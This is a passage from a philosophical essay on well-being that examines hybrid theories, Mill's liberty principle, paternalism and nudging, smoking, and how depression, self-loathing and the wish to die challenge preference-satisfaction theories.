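William Lauinger develops one version in *The Missing Desires Objection to Hybrid Theories of Well-Being*. He lists goods such as accomplishment, health, friendship, knowledge, pleasure and the experience of beauty, and holds that each is part of a person's well-being if, and only if, that person wants it. The person need not want the particular instance, so a song you have never heard of can be good for you if you want to hear beautiful things. Wanting money or fame for its own sake adds nothing, because neither is on the list. The grass-counter may still benefit from his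 enjoyment, since pleasure is on the list. Parfit's sketch is harsher, because he suggests that pleasure in many other kinds of things has no value.

The main difficulty concerns people who lack the relevant wants. On a hybrid theory, friendship does not benefit a person who does not want friends, however much we think they are missing. The philosopher David Brink thinks that an emotionally and intellectually shallow life is bad for someone with normal capacities, even if they would choose it after ideal deliberation.

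Lauinger replies that this hardly ever happens. He thinks nearly everybody has a stable, built-in desire for each of the basic goods, though they seldom notice these desires. The desire to experience beauty, for example, explains why the same man visits a museum one week and flies to the mountains the next. A woman who spends all her days alone may still want friendship, but go without it because other people have hurt her badly in the past or because she hates any change in her routine.

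This is plausible about many lonely people. But Lauinger presumes that the desire is there unless the evidence against it is very strong, and almost any lack of interest in friends could be put down to fear or habit. Pascal's claim that even people who hang themselves are seeking happiness has the same weakness. Lauinger admits that the desire is missing in a few rare cases, and says that we then have no compelling reason to think the good would be part of the person's well-being.

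He may be right that a friend would do no good to a woman who doesn't want one and would feel nothing. But suppose she used to want friends and an illness took that wish away. Most people would say the illness had harmed her, even if her friends kept visiting. A hybrid theorist can say that she no longer benefits from their visits, but not that she is missing anything she now wants.

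## Mill's principle of letting people pursue their own good

In *On Liberty* (1859), Mill argues that society may use power against a competent adult's will only to prevent harm to others. The person's own good, "either physical or moral", is not a sufficient reason. So even if everyone agreed that the man who counts blades of grass would be better off doing mathematics, they would have no right to make him do it. For Mill, the only freedom worth the name is "pursuing our own good in our own way", provided that other people remain free to pursue theirs.

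The principle applies to social pressure as well as to law, because Mill thought public opinion could tyrannise an eccentric as effectively as a government could. But other people may still reason with the grass-counter, plead with him and warn him. They may decide he is a fool, tell him so and keep out of his way. Mill objects only when they set out to punish him for his choice.

An obvious objection is that hardly anything people do affects only themselves. Mill admits this in *On Liberty*, and replies that society should intervene only when someone breaks a duty to others or poses a definite risk to somebody. A father who drinks away the money his children need deserves punishment for failing his children, and would deserve it equally if he had lost the money in a prudent investment. Society should not punish a man merely for being drunk, but it should punish a policeman who is drunk on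 duty. Where a person breaks no duty and hurts nobody in particular, Mill thinks society can put up with the inconvenience.

### Mill's reasons

Mill treats utility as the final test of all ethical questions and does not appeal to natural rights, so he has to show that people's lives go better, on the whole, when others leave them alone.

One reason to let people pursue their own good is that they usually know their own feelings and circumstances far better than anyone else, and care more about how their lives turn out. An official has to rely on general rules, which may be wrong or may not fit the case. Mill remarks that a man cannot get a pair of boots to fit him unless they are made to measure or he has a whole warehouse to choose from, and that fitting him with a life is no easier.

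The research on affective forecasting shows that people misjudge how strongly events will affect them, but it does not show that outsiders judge better. Outsiders also make mistakes, as when people greatly overestimated how often poor American women were in a bad mood. Mill's argument is weaker where the relevant facts are technical. A doctor knows a smoker's risk of lung cancer better than the smoker does, though not how much she enjoys a cigarette after dinner. Since the doctor can tell her the risk, this is a better argument for warnings than for force.

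Mill also thinks choosing is part of a good life. In *On Liberty*, he calls individuality one of the elements of well-being. He argues that someone who merely follows custom makes no real choice, and that judgement, like a muscle, improves only with use. He also says a sensible person's way of living is best for them "because it is his own mode", which suggests that choosing matters for more than the skills it develops. To reconcile this with his view that people desire only happiness for its own sake, he would have to count choosing as part of happiness, as he does virtue.

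This argument supports some liberties much more strongly than others. A woman whose parents choose her husband and career loses a lot of practice in running her own life, whereas a driver who must wear a seat belt loses almost none.

Mill thinks the strongest argument against public interference in purely personal conduct is that the public usually interferes wrongly and in the wrong place. When a majority decides questions of duty to others, it only has to judge its own interests, but when it decides how someone else should live, it is at best guessing at that person's good and often only consulting its own tastes. Mill mentions religious bigots who, when accused of ignoring other people's feelings, complain that those people hurt *their* feelings by continuing to worship in the wrong way.

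What people know about themselves and how often the public gets things wrong are matters of fact, and there are bound to be exceptions. Yet Mill calls a person's independence in their own affairs "absolute". He could say that people trying to identify the exceptions will make too many mistakes, so a firm rule works better than judging case by case, but that is also a factual claim. If researchers found a kind of interference that reliably worked, Mill would find it hard to object on grounds of utility alone.

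### Liberty and the theories of well-being

Mill's principle doesn't follow from the preference-satisfaction theory, because a person's free choice can frustrate their own preferences, as Audie's would have done at the contaminated stream. The principle may seem to follow because both give weight to what people want.

Suppose Petra, a nurse, smokes a packet a day and has tried four times to stop. Her cravings have a strength of 6 and fill two hours a day. Her wish to be free of cigarettes has a strength of 4 and lasts all sixteen of her waking hours. If she smokes, the sum from earlier gives 6 × 2 − 4 × 16 = −52 a day. If somebody stops her from smoking, it gives +52, even if her cravings never fade. Stopping her therefore satisfies her preferences better than leaving her free to smoke.

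Petra may also want others not to force her. If she has that preference all day at strength 3, force still scores higher, at +4 against −4. At strength 4, leaving her alone scores higher, at +12 against −12. Her liberty therefore depends, on the preference-satisfaction theory, on how much she minds losing it, whereas Mill's principle entitles her to it either way.

A hedonist can accept the principle, as Mill did, on the grounds that people who run their own lives are happier in the long run. An objective-list theorist can also accept it, either by putting freedom on the list or by holding that people have a right to make their own mistakes. Mill writes in *On Liberty* that a person's voluntary choice is "evidence that what he so chooses is desirable", or at least endurable, to that person. He does not say that getting what one chooses makes a life good. His proof of the principle of utility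 also treats desire as evidence, which can be misleading.

### Where Mill allows interference

The principle covers only people "in the maturity of their faculties". Adults may protect children from their own actions, and Mill wanted the state to require parents to have their children educated.

Mill also excluded whole societies from his principle. He compares "backward" peoples to children and says that "despotism is a legitimate mode of government in dealing with barbarians", provided that it aims at their improvement and achieves it. The question was a practical one for Mill, who worked from 1823 to 1858 for the East India Company, which ruled much of India. His stated test is whether people can improve through free and equal discussion, and he gives no evidence that Indian adults could not. His argument that people know their own circumstances best also counts against the exception,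 since a farmer in Bengal knew his circumstances better than an official in London did. Mill's principle is more consistent without this exception. The passage also illustrates a danger in any exception for incompetent people, because those who want to rule decide who is incompetent.

Another exception concerns a man who is about to cross an unsafe bridge. If there is no time to warn him, Mill says, a passer-by may seize him and turn him back without really infringing his liberty, because liberty consists in doing what one wants and he does not want to fall into the river. If the bridge is only risky, the passer-by should warn him and let him decide whether to cross, unless he is a child, delirious, or in "some state of excitement or absorption" that prevents him from thinking properly.

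Finally, Mill thinks the law should not enforce a contract in which someone sells himself into slavery. We respect a person's choices so that he can keep directing his own life, and this choice would end that. His staying a slave also would not show that he was content, as it might if he were free to leave. This exception is harder to reconcile with the rest of the book, because people give up future freedom whenever they take out a mortgage or join an army. Mill admits that life constantly requires such commitments, but he thinks people should be able to withdraw from nearly all of them, apart from those about money.

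### Feinberg and voluntary choice

The American philosopher Joel Feinberg built a general theory on the bridge case. In *Harm to Self* (1986), he accepts soft paternalism, which allows interference only when a choice is not voluntary enough, or to find out whether it is. He rejects hard paternalism, which allows interference for a person's own good even when their choice is fully voluntary. In his view, a choice made in delirium or ignorance is hardly the person's own, so preventing it is a bit like protecting them from somebody else.

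For Feinberg, a perfectly voluntary choice is made by a competent person who knows the relevant facts, is not threatened or manipulated, and is not exhausted, panicking, drugged or acting under a compulsion. Few real choices meet this standard, and most do not need to. A choice must be more voluntary when the risk is greater or the harm cannot be undone. A tired man can order a greasy breakfast, but if he asks for a sterilisation at the end of a night shift, the surgeon should tell him to come back after he has slept.

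In his 1971 essay *Legal Paternalism*, Feinberg imagines that Richard Roe asks his doctor for a drug and the doctor replies that it will harm him. If Roe says it won't, the two disagree about a fact, and the doctor can refuse without overriding Roe's values. If Roe says that harming himself is exactly what he wants, Feinberg thinks this is so unusual that the state may presume his choice is not voluntary until he shows that it is. If Roe says that he knows about the harm and that the pleasure will be worth it, Feinberg thinks the state has no business telling him his values are mistaken, provided he is well informed and calm.

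Soft paternalism can turn into hard paternalism. If the standard for voluntariness rises with the danger, an official who disapproves of a dangerous choice can nearly always find some ignorance or agitation behind it. Feinberg's theory protects people better when the official has to point to a specific defect that would also count against a choice the official approved of. The tired man's exhaustion passes this test because it would be an equally good reason to delay if he were agreeing to donate a kidney.

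### Coercion for people's own ends

Sarah Conly, another American philosopher, argues in *Against Autonomy* (2013) that Mill overestimated how well people choose. Psychologists have found that people give too much weight to the present, assume bad luck will happen to others, and are influenced by how options are presented. Since everyone has these faults and learning about them does not cure them, Conly thinks advice is often not enough. She therefore defends laws that remove bad options, including a ban on cigarettes.

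Conly thinks that people are bad at choosing the means to their own ends, and that the law should help them. She does not claim to know better than they do what they should want from life. She accepts a ban only if it prevents something that conflicts with people's own long-term goals, it works, its benefits outweigh its drawbacks, and there is no more efficient way to get the same result.

Critics call this disrespectful. Conly answers that it isn't insulting to recognise a weakness that everyone shares, including lawmakers. This invites Mill's objection that lawmakers will make mistakes too. A committee with months to study the evidence has some advantages over a hungry shopper, but it also faces pressure from lobbyists and from voters who may want to ban whatever they dislike. So Conly's argument is strongest where there is evidence of how a measure has worked, as with seat-belt laws,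 and weaker where its effects can only be predicted.

Her condition about long-term goals is also harder to apply than it looks. Someone may want both to live to ninety and to enjoy smoking, and a lawmaker who counts only long life as a real goal has chosen between that person's goals.

### "As judged by themselves"

In *Nudge* (2008), the economist Richard Thaler and the lawyer Cass Sunstein recommend helping people without forcing them, by changing how options are presented while keeping them all available at about the same price. If a cafeteria puts the fruit in front and the cake at the back, more people will take fruit, but anyone can still have cake. Thaler and Sunstein say nudges should "make choosers better off, as judged by themselves". They think some influence is unavoidable, because a cafeteria has to arrange its food in some order.

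*Misconceptions about nudges* points out that some nudges, such as calorie labels and warnings, strengthen people's ability to choose for themselves. Mill would have accepted these. He thought the law could require a warning label on poison, because the buyer "cannot wish not to know" that it is dangerous. Moving the cake, however, works whether or not the customer thinks about it. The philosophers Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch argued in 2010 that this kind of influence, unlike rational persuasion, reduces people's control over their own decisions. Sunstein has since taken up a related worry in *Manipulation* (2025), where he argues that people have a right not to be manipulated.

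"As judged by themselves" cannot simply mean "as shown by what they choose", or a nudge would have nothing to improve. Thaler and Sunstein say that people often make decisions they would not have made with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control. Their standard is therefore something like an informed preference plus willpower. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, call the attempt to work out what people would have chosen without these failings "preference purification".

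They argue that there is often no true preference to recover. In a 1990 experiment, students who had just been given a coffee mug typically wanted $7.12 to part with it, while students choosing between a mug and money typically valued the mug at $3.12. Owning the mug hardly seems a good reason to more than double its price, so something has gone wrong. But the experiment doesn't show whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low.

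Infante and colleagues imagine SuperReasoner, who has perfect information, attention, reasoning and self-control but is otherwise just like Joe, an ordinary cafeteria customer who takes cake or fruit depending on which is in front. SuperReasoner knows exactly what the fruit would do for his health and how much he would enjoy the cake. But he cannot calculate how much health a given amount of enjoyment is worth, so he may find that neither option is better overall. He still feels drawn to whatever is in front, as Joe does, and he makes no error if he takes it. In that case, the cafeteria director cannot find out what Joe "really" prefers by asking what Joe would choose if he reasoned perfectly.

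Critics object that purified preferences assume a perfectly rational person trapped inside a faulty psychological shell. In *The Econ within or the Econ above?* (2023), Lukas Beck replies that we can defend purified preferences without this assumption. He appeals to structural rationality, which concerns whether a person's attitudes fit together, not how the person reasons. A purified preference could then be the one a person ought to have, given everything else they care about, and need not already exist inside them.

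Thoma (2026) takes on this more plausible version in *The precision fallacy*. Suppose a woman is looking for a flat and cares about size, a short commute and being near nature.

| | Size | Commute | Nature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat C | Small | Medium | Close |
| Flat D | Medium | Short | Far |
| Flat E | Large | Long | Medium distance |

She prefers D to C because it is larger and has a shorter commute. She prefers E to D because it is larger and nearer to nature. But she prefers C to E because it has a shorter commute and is nearer to nature. Her preferences are circular, so if rationality requires consistency, she ought to change one of them. Reversing any one of the three would make them consistent, but which flat ranks first depends on which one she reverses. If nothing else she wants settles which to reverse, there is no fact about which flat is best for her by her own standards until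 she decides.

Thoma calls it a fallacy to conclude that, because people ought to have precise preferences, we can measure their welfare precisely before they do. This matters because planners who need a definite answer tend to supply it from their own values. They may assume, for example, that anyone who takes a sugary snack at the checkout really wanted something healthier. Thoma does not say that planners must ignore health, but if they favour it where people's own wants are unsettled, they should say so, answer to voters, and stop claiming only to help people get what they already want. Otherwise, planners can rank options only where people choose consistently, setting aside choices based on clear mistakes such as false beliefs, and leave the rest undecided.

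### A smoker who wants to stop

Smoking is a good test of all these views because many smokers seem to act against their own wishes. According to the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, about 68% of American adults who smoked in 2022 wanted to quit and about 53% had tried in the past year, but fewer than 9% had succeeded.

The Institute of Economic Affairs, a British free-market think tank, is sceptical. *Talk is cheap*, on its website, treats the gap between what smokers say and what they do as a classic case of stated preferences differing from revealed ones. Saying "I want to quit" takes no effort, and some smokers probably say it because they think they should. But Petra's four failed attempts to stop are also behaviour, and they caused her a good deal of misery. Her purchases during a craving are no better a guide to her preferences than what she does the rest of the time.

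Mill lists smoking with rowing and chess as tastes people can have without blame. He did not know how many smokers it kills. On his principle, the law can still require warnings and stop Petra from smoking where others have to breathe the smoke. He rejects taxing drink to discourage drinking, because such a tax differs only in degree from a ban, but he accepts heavy taxes on drink to raise money the state needs. He would presumably say the same about tobacco. The economists Jonathan Gruber and Sendhil Mullainathan found in 2005 that higher cigarette taxes in the United States and Canada made the people most likely to smoke report being happier. A hedonist could take this as a reason to tax cigarettes for smokers' own good, against Mill's view that such interference usually fails.

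On Feinberg's view, the question is whether Petra's smoking is voluntary enough. Addiction and the age at which most smokers begin both count against it. Nearly nine in ten American adults who smoke daily first tried a cigarette by the age of 18, when many of them were still children by Mill's standard too. But Petra is well informed and capable of deciding to see a doctor. Feinberg's theory seems to support making it easier for her to stop, or making her wait before she can buy more, better than taking the decision away from her permanently.

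The test "as judged by themselves" works best for people like Petra. Even Infante and colleagues allow that it may be reasonable to model a drug user who keeps trying and failing to quit as having a far-sighted self at odds with an impulsive one. In a separate paper, Sugden (2016) argues that Thaler and Sunstein switch between two readings of their test. On one reading, it applies widely but no longer rules out paternalism. On the other, people really do want to make the choices that nudges encourage, but this is true in far fewer cases than Thaler and Sunstein suppose. Sunstein (2017), in *'Better Off, as Judged by Themselves'*, replies by distinguishing cases in which people already have clear preferences, have a self-control problem, or would be content with more than one outcome. Petra has a self-control problem, as her own repeated attempts show.

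A smoker who wants to quit can ask for help in advance, so nobody needs to override her will to help her. In an experiment in the Philippines, published in 2010 by the economists Xavier Giné, Dean Karlan and Jonathan Zinman, smokers could put money into an account and lose it if they failed a urine test six months later. Only 11% of those offered the account signed up. Smokers offered it were about 3 percentage points more likely to pass the test than those who were not, and the difference was still there after a year. Mill could hardly object to this scheme. But it helps only people who want to quit enough to risk their savings, and most of those who turned it down either did not want to quit that much or did not trust themselves to succeed.

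Petra's colleague Otto enjoys smoking and is afraid of cancer but, unlike her, has never decided how to weigh one against the other. Some days he says he ought to stop, and other days he says life is short. Thoma's argument applies to him, because his own wants may not settle whether he would be better off stopping. An official who hides the cigarettes behind the counter for Otto's sake is choosing for him, even if the official is right that he would live longer.

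Conly's ban would apply to Petra and Otto alike, and also to a contented smoker who knows the risks and accepts them. She could point out that there are few such people. In a 2004 survey of more than 9,000 smokers in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia, Geoffrey Fong and his colleagues found that about 90% would not start smoking if they could live their lives again. But a smoker who regrets starting may not want the law to make him stop. He may be seventy and used to smoking, and prefer to carry on.

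Some lawmakers have tried to avoid this problem by exempting everyone who already smokes. In November 2025 the Maldives began enforcing a lifelong ban on tobacco for people born after 2006. Such a law does not help Petra. It restricts people who are mostly not yet addicted, so addiction is no reason to call their choice involuntary. But they are also the most likely to underestimate how hard it will be to stop.

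## Despair as a problem for the theory

According to the preference-satisfaction theory, a person's life goes well to the extent that they get what they want. This is hard to defend when despair has changed those wants. A person in despair may want almost nothing, may want to do badly, or may want to die, and each raises a different problem.

### Wanting nothing

Suppose Tomas, a schoolteacher, has good friends and teaches well, and his wishes for these things have a combined strength of 8. He also wants to marry and to finish a textbook, with a combined strength of 12, and has done neither. If we ignore how long each wish lasts, his well-being is 8 − 12 = −4. Then he becomes severely depressed and stops caring about all these things. He now has only two wishes, each with a strength of 1. He wants to be left alone in a dark room, which he is, and he wants the dog next door to stop barking,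 which it doesn't. His well-being is now 1 − 1 = 0, so the formula implies that the illness has made his life better.

Andrew Spaid's *Desire Satisfaction Theories and the Problem of Depression* (2020) argues that depressed people have very few desires but satisfy nearly all of them, so the theory seems to count them as fairly well off.

In *Depression and the Problem of Absent Desires*, Tully (2017) develops the objection from anhedonia, the loss of interest or pleasure in nearly everything. Some depressed people have no drive to do anything but still enjoy a meal once it is in front of them. Others have lost the enjoyment too, and Tully thinks this can destroy desire altogether. When dinner with friends stops being pleasant, a person expects less from the next one, makes less effort to go, and eventually sees no point in going.

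His most extreme example comes from Viktor Frankl, an Austrian psychiatrist who survived the Nazi concentration camps. Frankl described prisoners who one day stayed on their bunks and stopped eating, washing or reporting for work. Threats did not frighten them, and they hardly seemed to feel punishment. If these men wanted nothing, they had no desires to frustrate. The theory then implies that they were not badly off, that freedom would not have benefited them, and that a beating did not harm them. These conclusions are harder to accept about living, conscious prisoners than about the dead, since death arguably leaves nobody to harm.

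The most direct reply is that depressed people usually do want things. In the American Philosophical Association's *Depression and the Good* (2023), Brendan de Kenessey rejects the idea that severe depression removes desire. When he lay in bed unable to move, he desperately wanted to get up and be normal again, but felt as if someone had handcuffed him to the bedposts. Swartzer (2015) quotes a father who had always hated the idea of electroshock therapy but had it so that he could attend his son's wedding. On the day of the wedding, he could not get out of bed, and it broke his heart.

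Mariqueo-Russell concludes that depression often leaves people's desires in place but stops those desires from motivating them. If this has happened to Tomas, he still wants everything he wanted before, but he no longer sees his friends or teaches, so desires he used to satisfy are now frustrated. He probably also wants to be well again. Suppose that desire has a strength of 10.

| Wants that count | Before the illness | During the illness |
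|---|---|---|
| Only those he acts on or shows interest in | −4 | 0 |
| Also those he can no longer act on | −4 | −20 |
| Also his wish to be well | −4 | −30 |

This reply fits the experiments in which depressed people wanted to be happy almost as much as others did. It requires theorists to give up the idea that people are always moved most by what they want most. An economist who infers preferences from behaviour cannot use this reply, because Tomas's behaviour shows only that he prefers to stay in bed.

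De Kenessey's case also makes Frankl's prisoners harder to interpret. Anyone watching de Kenessey would have wrongly concluded that he had no interest in getting up. Frankl was a psychiatrist and lived among the prisoners, but he too was judging from the outside. Mariqueo-Russell doubts that anyone can be conscious and want nothing, since even the simplest conscious creature seems to want some feelings to stop.

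Tully would say that the theory still needs an answer for a person who really has lost every desire. It cannot appeal to the wish to be well, because such a person no longer has it. Appealing to that wish also cannot explain why depression is bad for animals and small children, who can become depressed but probably have no wishes about their own wishes.

Perhaps depressed people still have hidden desires, as sleeping people do. Most of their desires return when they recover, and it would be strange if they had to form them all again. Tully answers that some never return, and that recovery is slow enough for people to form many of them again. He also doubts that fulfilling a hidden desire does any good. He imagines being depressed and losing his taste for lasagne, his favourite dish. A friend makes it to cheer him up, and he can taste the cheese and the tomato but gets no pleasure from them,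 so it is hard to see how he has benefited.

Mariqueo-Russell replies that what he wanted was to *enjoy* lasagne, which he has not done. This is plausible for food but does not apply to wishes that have little to do with enjoyment, such as Tomas's wish to finish his textbook. Yu (2025), in *Well‑Being, Depression, and Desire*, argues that the problem arises only for depressed people who feel nothing at all, and that even they probably have hidden desires whose frustration is bad for them. But if an injury destroyed whatever in the brain sustained those desires, they would be gone rather than hidden.

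A theorist could count the person's past desires. Tomas wanted friends for thirty years and has been indifferent to them for three months, so giving the old desire more weight seems reasonable. But people also abandon desires without being ill. Tully imagines having once wanted to be an astronaut and no longer caring. If old desires still counted, his life would be worse for every ambition he had outgrown. The theorist needs a reason to count desires that illness removed but not those the person outgrew. Calling the change caused by illness unhealthy seems to assume that friends were good for Tomas all along.

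Informed-desire accounts face a similar difficulty. Railton's fully informed adviser would presumably want Tomas to recover. Tully asks where this wish comes from. Facts and logic can help someone who wants to see his family work out how to reach them, but they cannot make him care about his family if he cares about nothing. If the adviser does care, something other than Tomas's desires has determined what is good for him.

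Theorists can also say that depression is bad because of what it prevents. Mariqueo-Russell uses this explanation for the Russian novelist Leo Tolstoy, who wrote that if a fairy had offered to grant his wishes, he would not have known what to ask for. Without his depression, Tolstoy would have formed new desires and fulfilled them. This shows that he was worse off than he might have been, but not that he was badly off. The explanation also seems to give everyone a reason to acquire desires that are easy to fulfil. Mariqueo-Russell denies that people have such a reason, and accepts that Tolstoy therefore had no self-interested reason to seek a cure. He admits that this is "somewhat unsettling".

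In *Ill-Being for Desire Satisfactionists*, Heathwood (2022) proposes that what is bad for people is getting something they are averse to, meaning something they find genuinely unappealing. The formula favours Tomas's illness because it makes the more usual assumption that an unfulfilled desire is bad for a person. On a cloudy day, someone who longs for sunshine does seem worse off than someone who doesn't care about the weather. But suppose a train passenger hears a rumour of free beer and would love one, yet won't mind at all if the rumour is false. Heathwood tentatively concludes that missing the beer is not bad in itself for this passenger.

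If Tomas would have loved to marry and finish his book but did not mind that he hadn't, we should not subtract the 12. His well-being was then 8 before the illness and 0 during it, so the illness harmed him. If he also hates how he feels, with a strength of 9, his well-being during the illness falls to −9. But if he did mind being single and not having finished his book, the original calculation applies. A prisoner who is indifferent even to pain has no aversions, so his score is still zero.

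Theorists can accept that score and say that such a person cannot be benefited or harmed. Tully has no decisive argument against this, but points out that anyone who also thinks acts are wrong only because of their effects on well-being would have to conclude that beating the prisoners is not wrong.

Hedonism can explain why ordinary depression is bad for Tomas, because he feels miserable and misery is bad for him whatever he wants. But it also implies that someone who truly feels nothing has zero well-being. An objective-list theory does better, since it implies that the prisoners had lost the goods of friendship, health and purpose whether or not they minded. To explain why they were badly off, and did not merely lack good things, the theory also needs a list of bad things. Heathwood shows that this list must be drawn up with care. If knowledge is good and ignorance is therefore bad, everyone's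 life is infinitely bad, because there are infinitely many truths that nobody will ever know.

### Wanting to do badly

People who loathe themselves may know what would be good for them and still not want it. The American philosopher Stephen Darwall discusses such people in *Welfare and Rational Care* (2002). Suppose Lena knows she would be better off with treatment, company and regular sleep, but thinks she does not matter and her good is not worth pursuing. More information might not change her mind, because she already has the relevant facts. If her good were simply what she wanted for herself, or would want if she were well informed, then treatment might not be good for her and she would be confused to say that it was, but she does not seem confused.

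Darwall proposes that a person's good is what one should want for them out of care for them. Lena's sister loves her and wants her to get treatment for Lena's sake. Lena can agree that this is the right thing to want for someone one cares about, and add that she does not care about herself. Darwall's proposal also repairs a weakness in Railton's theory, which did not require the ideal adviser to be kind.

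Darwall's definition would be circular if caring for people just meant wanting what is good for them. He answers that care is a familiar attitude towards a person, like sympathy, which we can recognise before we have a theory of anyone's good. A harder problem is that people who care for someone also want things for them besides their good. A mother may want her son to confess to a crime, for his own sake, even though he will be worse off in prison. Darwall's definition also does not by itself settle whether the sister should want Lena to be happy, to have friends or to get what she wants. It does suggest that getting what she wants is not enough, since nobody who cared for Lena would want her self-loathing wishes to come true.

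Lena may go further and want her life to go badly. On a global theory, which identifies a person's good with the whole life they would most like to lead, the worst life for her would then be the best. A theory that adds up separate desires leads to a contradiction, which *A paradox for some theories of welfare* (Bradley 2007) discusses at length. Suppose Lena wants, with a strength of 10, that her life go badly, meaning that its total is below zero, and that all her other desires together come to −4. If her life goes badly, this desire is satisfied and raises the total to 6, so her life does not go badly. If her life does not go badly, the desire is frustrated and the total is −4 or lower, so her life does go badly.

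1. Suppose that her wish is fulfilled. It adds 10, so her total is −4 + 10 = 6. Her life is going well, so the wish is not fulfilled after all.
2. Suppose that it is not fulfilled. It subtracts 10, so her total is −4 − 10 = −14. Her life is going badly, so the wish is fulfilled after all.

The same contradiction arises whenever her other desires add up to a total *x* that is at least −10 and less than 10. If the wish is fulfilled, her total is *x* + 10, which is never below zero. If it is not fulfilled, her total is *x* − 10, which is always below zero. Outside this range there is no contradiction. At *x* = −15 the wish is fulfilled and her total is −5, so she is badly off, but less so because she got her wish. At *x* = 15 the wish is frustrated and she is well off, with a total of 5.

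According to Bradley, Heathwood replies that the problem lies in desire, not in the theory. Wanting most of one's own desires to be frustrated can produce the same contradiction under any theory of well-being. If we conclude that nobody can have that desire, we can say the same about Lena's. Bradley objects that Lena's wish becomes contradictory only if the preference-satisfaction theory is true, so it poses no problem for hedonism.

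In *Preferentism and the Paradox of Desire*, Skow (2009) considers an argument that nobody can have Lena's wish, but he finds it unconvincing. On one account, to want something is to be disposed to bring about some possible situations and not others, and Lena's wish does not sort the possibilities consistently. Skow imagines a self-loathing man in a bar who understands what it is for a life to go badly and says he wants his own to go badly. It would be strange to tell him that he is mistaken about what he wants. Anyone who denies that such a wish is possible must also explain away other cases. Suppose that A wants only that B do well, and B wants only that A do badly. If A is doing well, A's wish is fulfilled, so B is doing well too. But B is doing well only if A is doing badly. Neither wish looks impossible, and neither is about the person who has it.

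We might instead refuse to count Lena's wish. But a rule that ignores desires about one's own desires would also exclude a smoker's wish to be free of her cravings, and a rule that ignores unworthy desires requires theorists to say which ones are unworthy. Bradley describes Jeff, who has done terrible things and wants his life to go badly because justice requires it. His wish seems more admirable than a wish to go on enjoying himself.

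Skow's own solution is to let desires be partly fulfilled. Suppose that well-being at any moment can range from −40 to 40. Lena's wish is completely fulfilled at −40, completely frustrated at 40, and neither at zero, so at a level *W* it is fulfilled to the degree −*W*/40. Her well-being must then satisfy

*W* = −4 + 10 × (−*W*/40),

which gives *W* = −3.2. Her wish is fulfilled to a degree of 0.08, which adds 0.8 to the −4. She is doing slightly badly, her wish has come slightly true, and there is no contradiction. The exact figures depend on the assumed limits, but a solution exists whenever fulfilment changes smoothly with well-being.

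This approach requires theorists to explain partial fulfilment. Skow suspects that a runner who hopes to finish a marathon in three hours and takes three hours and one minute has had her wish fulfilled to some degree, but he has no general rule for working out the degree. He also has to deny that anyone could want, in an all-or-nothing way, to have well-being below zero. These seem like minor drawbacks. I find the result outside the paradoxical range more troubling, because it implies that a woman who wants to do badly is always partly consoled by doing badly.

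Simple hedonism avoids the paradox because a pleasure counts the same whether or not what the person enjoys is real. For the same reason, it implies that people should plug into the experience machine. Hedonists who try to avoid this by giving more weight to pleasure in things that are true run into the paradox, since someone can take pleasure in the thought that their life is going badly. Objective-list theorists who count achievement as a good also run into it, because a person can make it their goal to have a bad life.

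### Wanting to die

If what a person most wants is for their life to end, a global preference theory seems to imply that death would be best for them. Theorists who count only informed preferences can avoid this implication when the person is not thinking clearly. Richard Brandt gave the classic account of how that happens in *The Morality and Rationality of Suicide* (1975). He treats the decision as a choice between possible futures, including one in which the person dies now, and holds that the rational choice is the one they would make with all the relevant information clearly in mind.

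Brandt thought that depression distorts this comparison. It narrows the range of futures a person considers, so that someone whose marriage has failed compares death with being alone forever and never thinks of meeting someone else. It makes good outcomes seem less likely than they are. It also makes them seem less attractive, because a person who cannot enjoy anything now finds it hard to believe that they ever will. Present misery is also more vivid than the prospect of next year. Brandt concluded that people should give their future preferences as much weight as their present ones.

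Suppose Tomas wants to die. If he lives, his depression will last another eight months at −30 a month, followed by thirty years at a modest 5 a month. The total is 8 × (−30) + 360 × 5 = 1,560, so on a theory that adds up desires over a whole life, he would do far better to live. Most of that total comes from desires he does not have now. He could object that the same reasoning supports accepting the billionaire's drug. But the cases differ because the desires Tomas would recover are mostly ones he had before he was ill, and nobody would be replacing his attachments with others.

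Brandt did not think wanting to die is always a mistake. If Tomas's remaining months would all be like the present ones, the sum would be negative, and the theory would imply that a shorter life was better for him. Tully (2018) argues in *Parsing the Blues* that it can be permissible to let people with depression choose assisted suicide.

Some psychologists have claimed that depressed people see more accurately than others. In 1979 Lauren Alloy and Lyn Abramson asked students how much control they had over a light that sometimes came on when they pressed a button and sometimes when they didn't. Students who were not depressed often thought they had control when they had none, while depressed students judged more accurately. In 2022 Amelia Dev and her colleagues repeated the experiment and did not find this pattern. Even if depressed people do judge their control over a light more accurately,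 they may not be more accurate about the next thirty years of their lives.

People in despair can still be right about some things. De Kenessey says that depression is sometimes a nearly inevitable response to intolerable circumstances, such as solitary confinement. In his own depression, he was right that he would never be a great philosopher like Kant or Plato, as he had wanted, but he misjudged his life because he could not appreciate anything else in it. He began to recover when he gave up the ambition. During an earlier depression, he had stood at the Grand Canyon and it had looked as flat as a painted background. Someone in that condition may have every fact right and still be a poor judge of whether life is worth living, since part of the evidence is what it is like to enjoy things.

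For hedonists, whatever Tomas wants, death is bad for him if his future would contain more pleasure than suffering, and good for him if it would contain less. This handles temporary depression easily, but it also implies that a woman in constant pain who wants to live to see her grandchild born may be better off dead. On a preference theory, her wish counts in favour of living. An objective-list theorist can agree with her, because love and knowledge may make a painful life worth having. But an objective-list theory could also imply that someone in agony who begs for death has a life worth continuing, if it contains enough of the other goods.

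Many people who want to die might not want to if their suffering could stop some other way, so they are not a clear exception to the claim that nearly everyone wants happiness. In a 2013 paper by Alexis May and David Klonsky, people who had attempted suicide most strongly endorsed unbearable mental pain and hopelessness as their reasons. Most such people presumably want the pain to stop, and want to die because they believe nothing else will stop it. Their wish is evidence that people want freedom from suffering. It also fits Mill's qualification that people desire happiness so far as they believe they can attain it.

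If death ends all experience, people who want to die to escape pain are willing to give up every future pleasure to do so. That shows how much more suffering can matter to people than happiness does. Pascal thought such people are seeking happiness, but that does not follow from their wish to escape pain.

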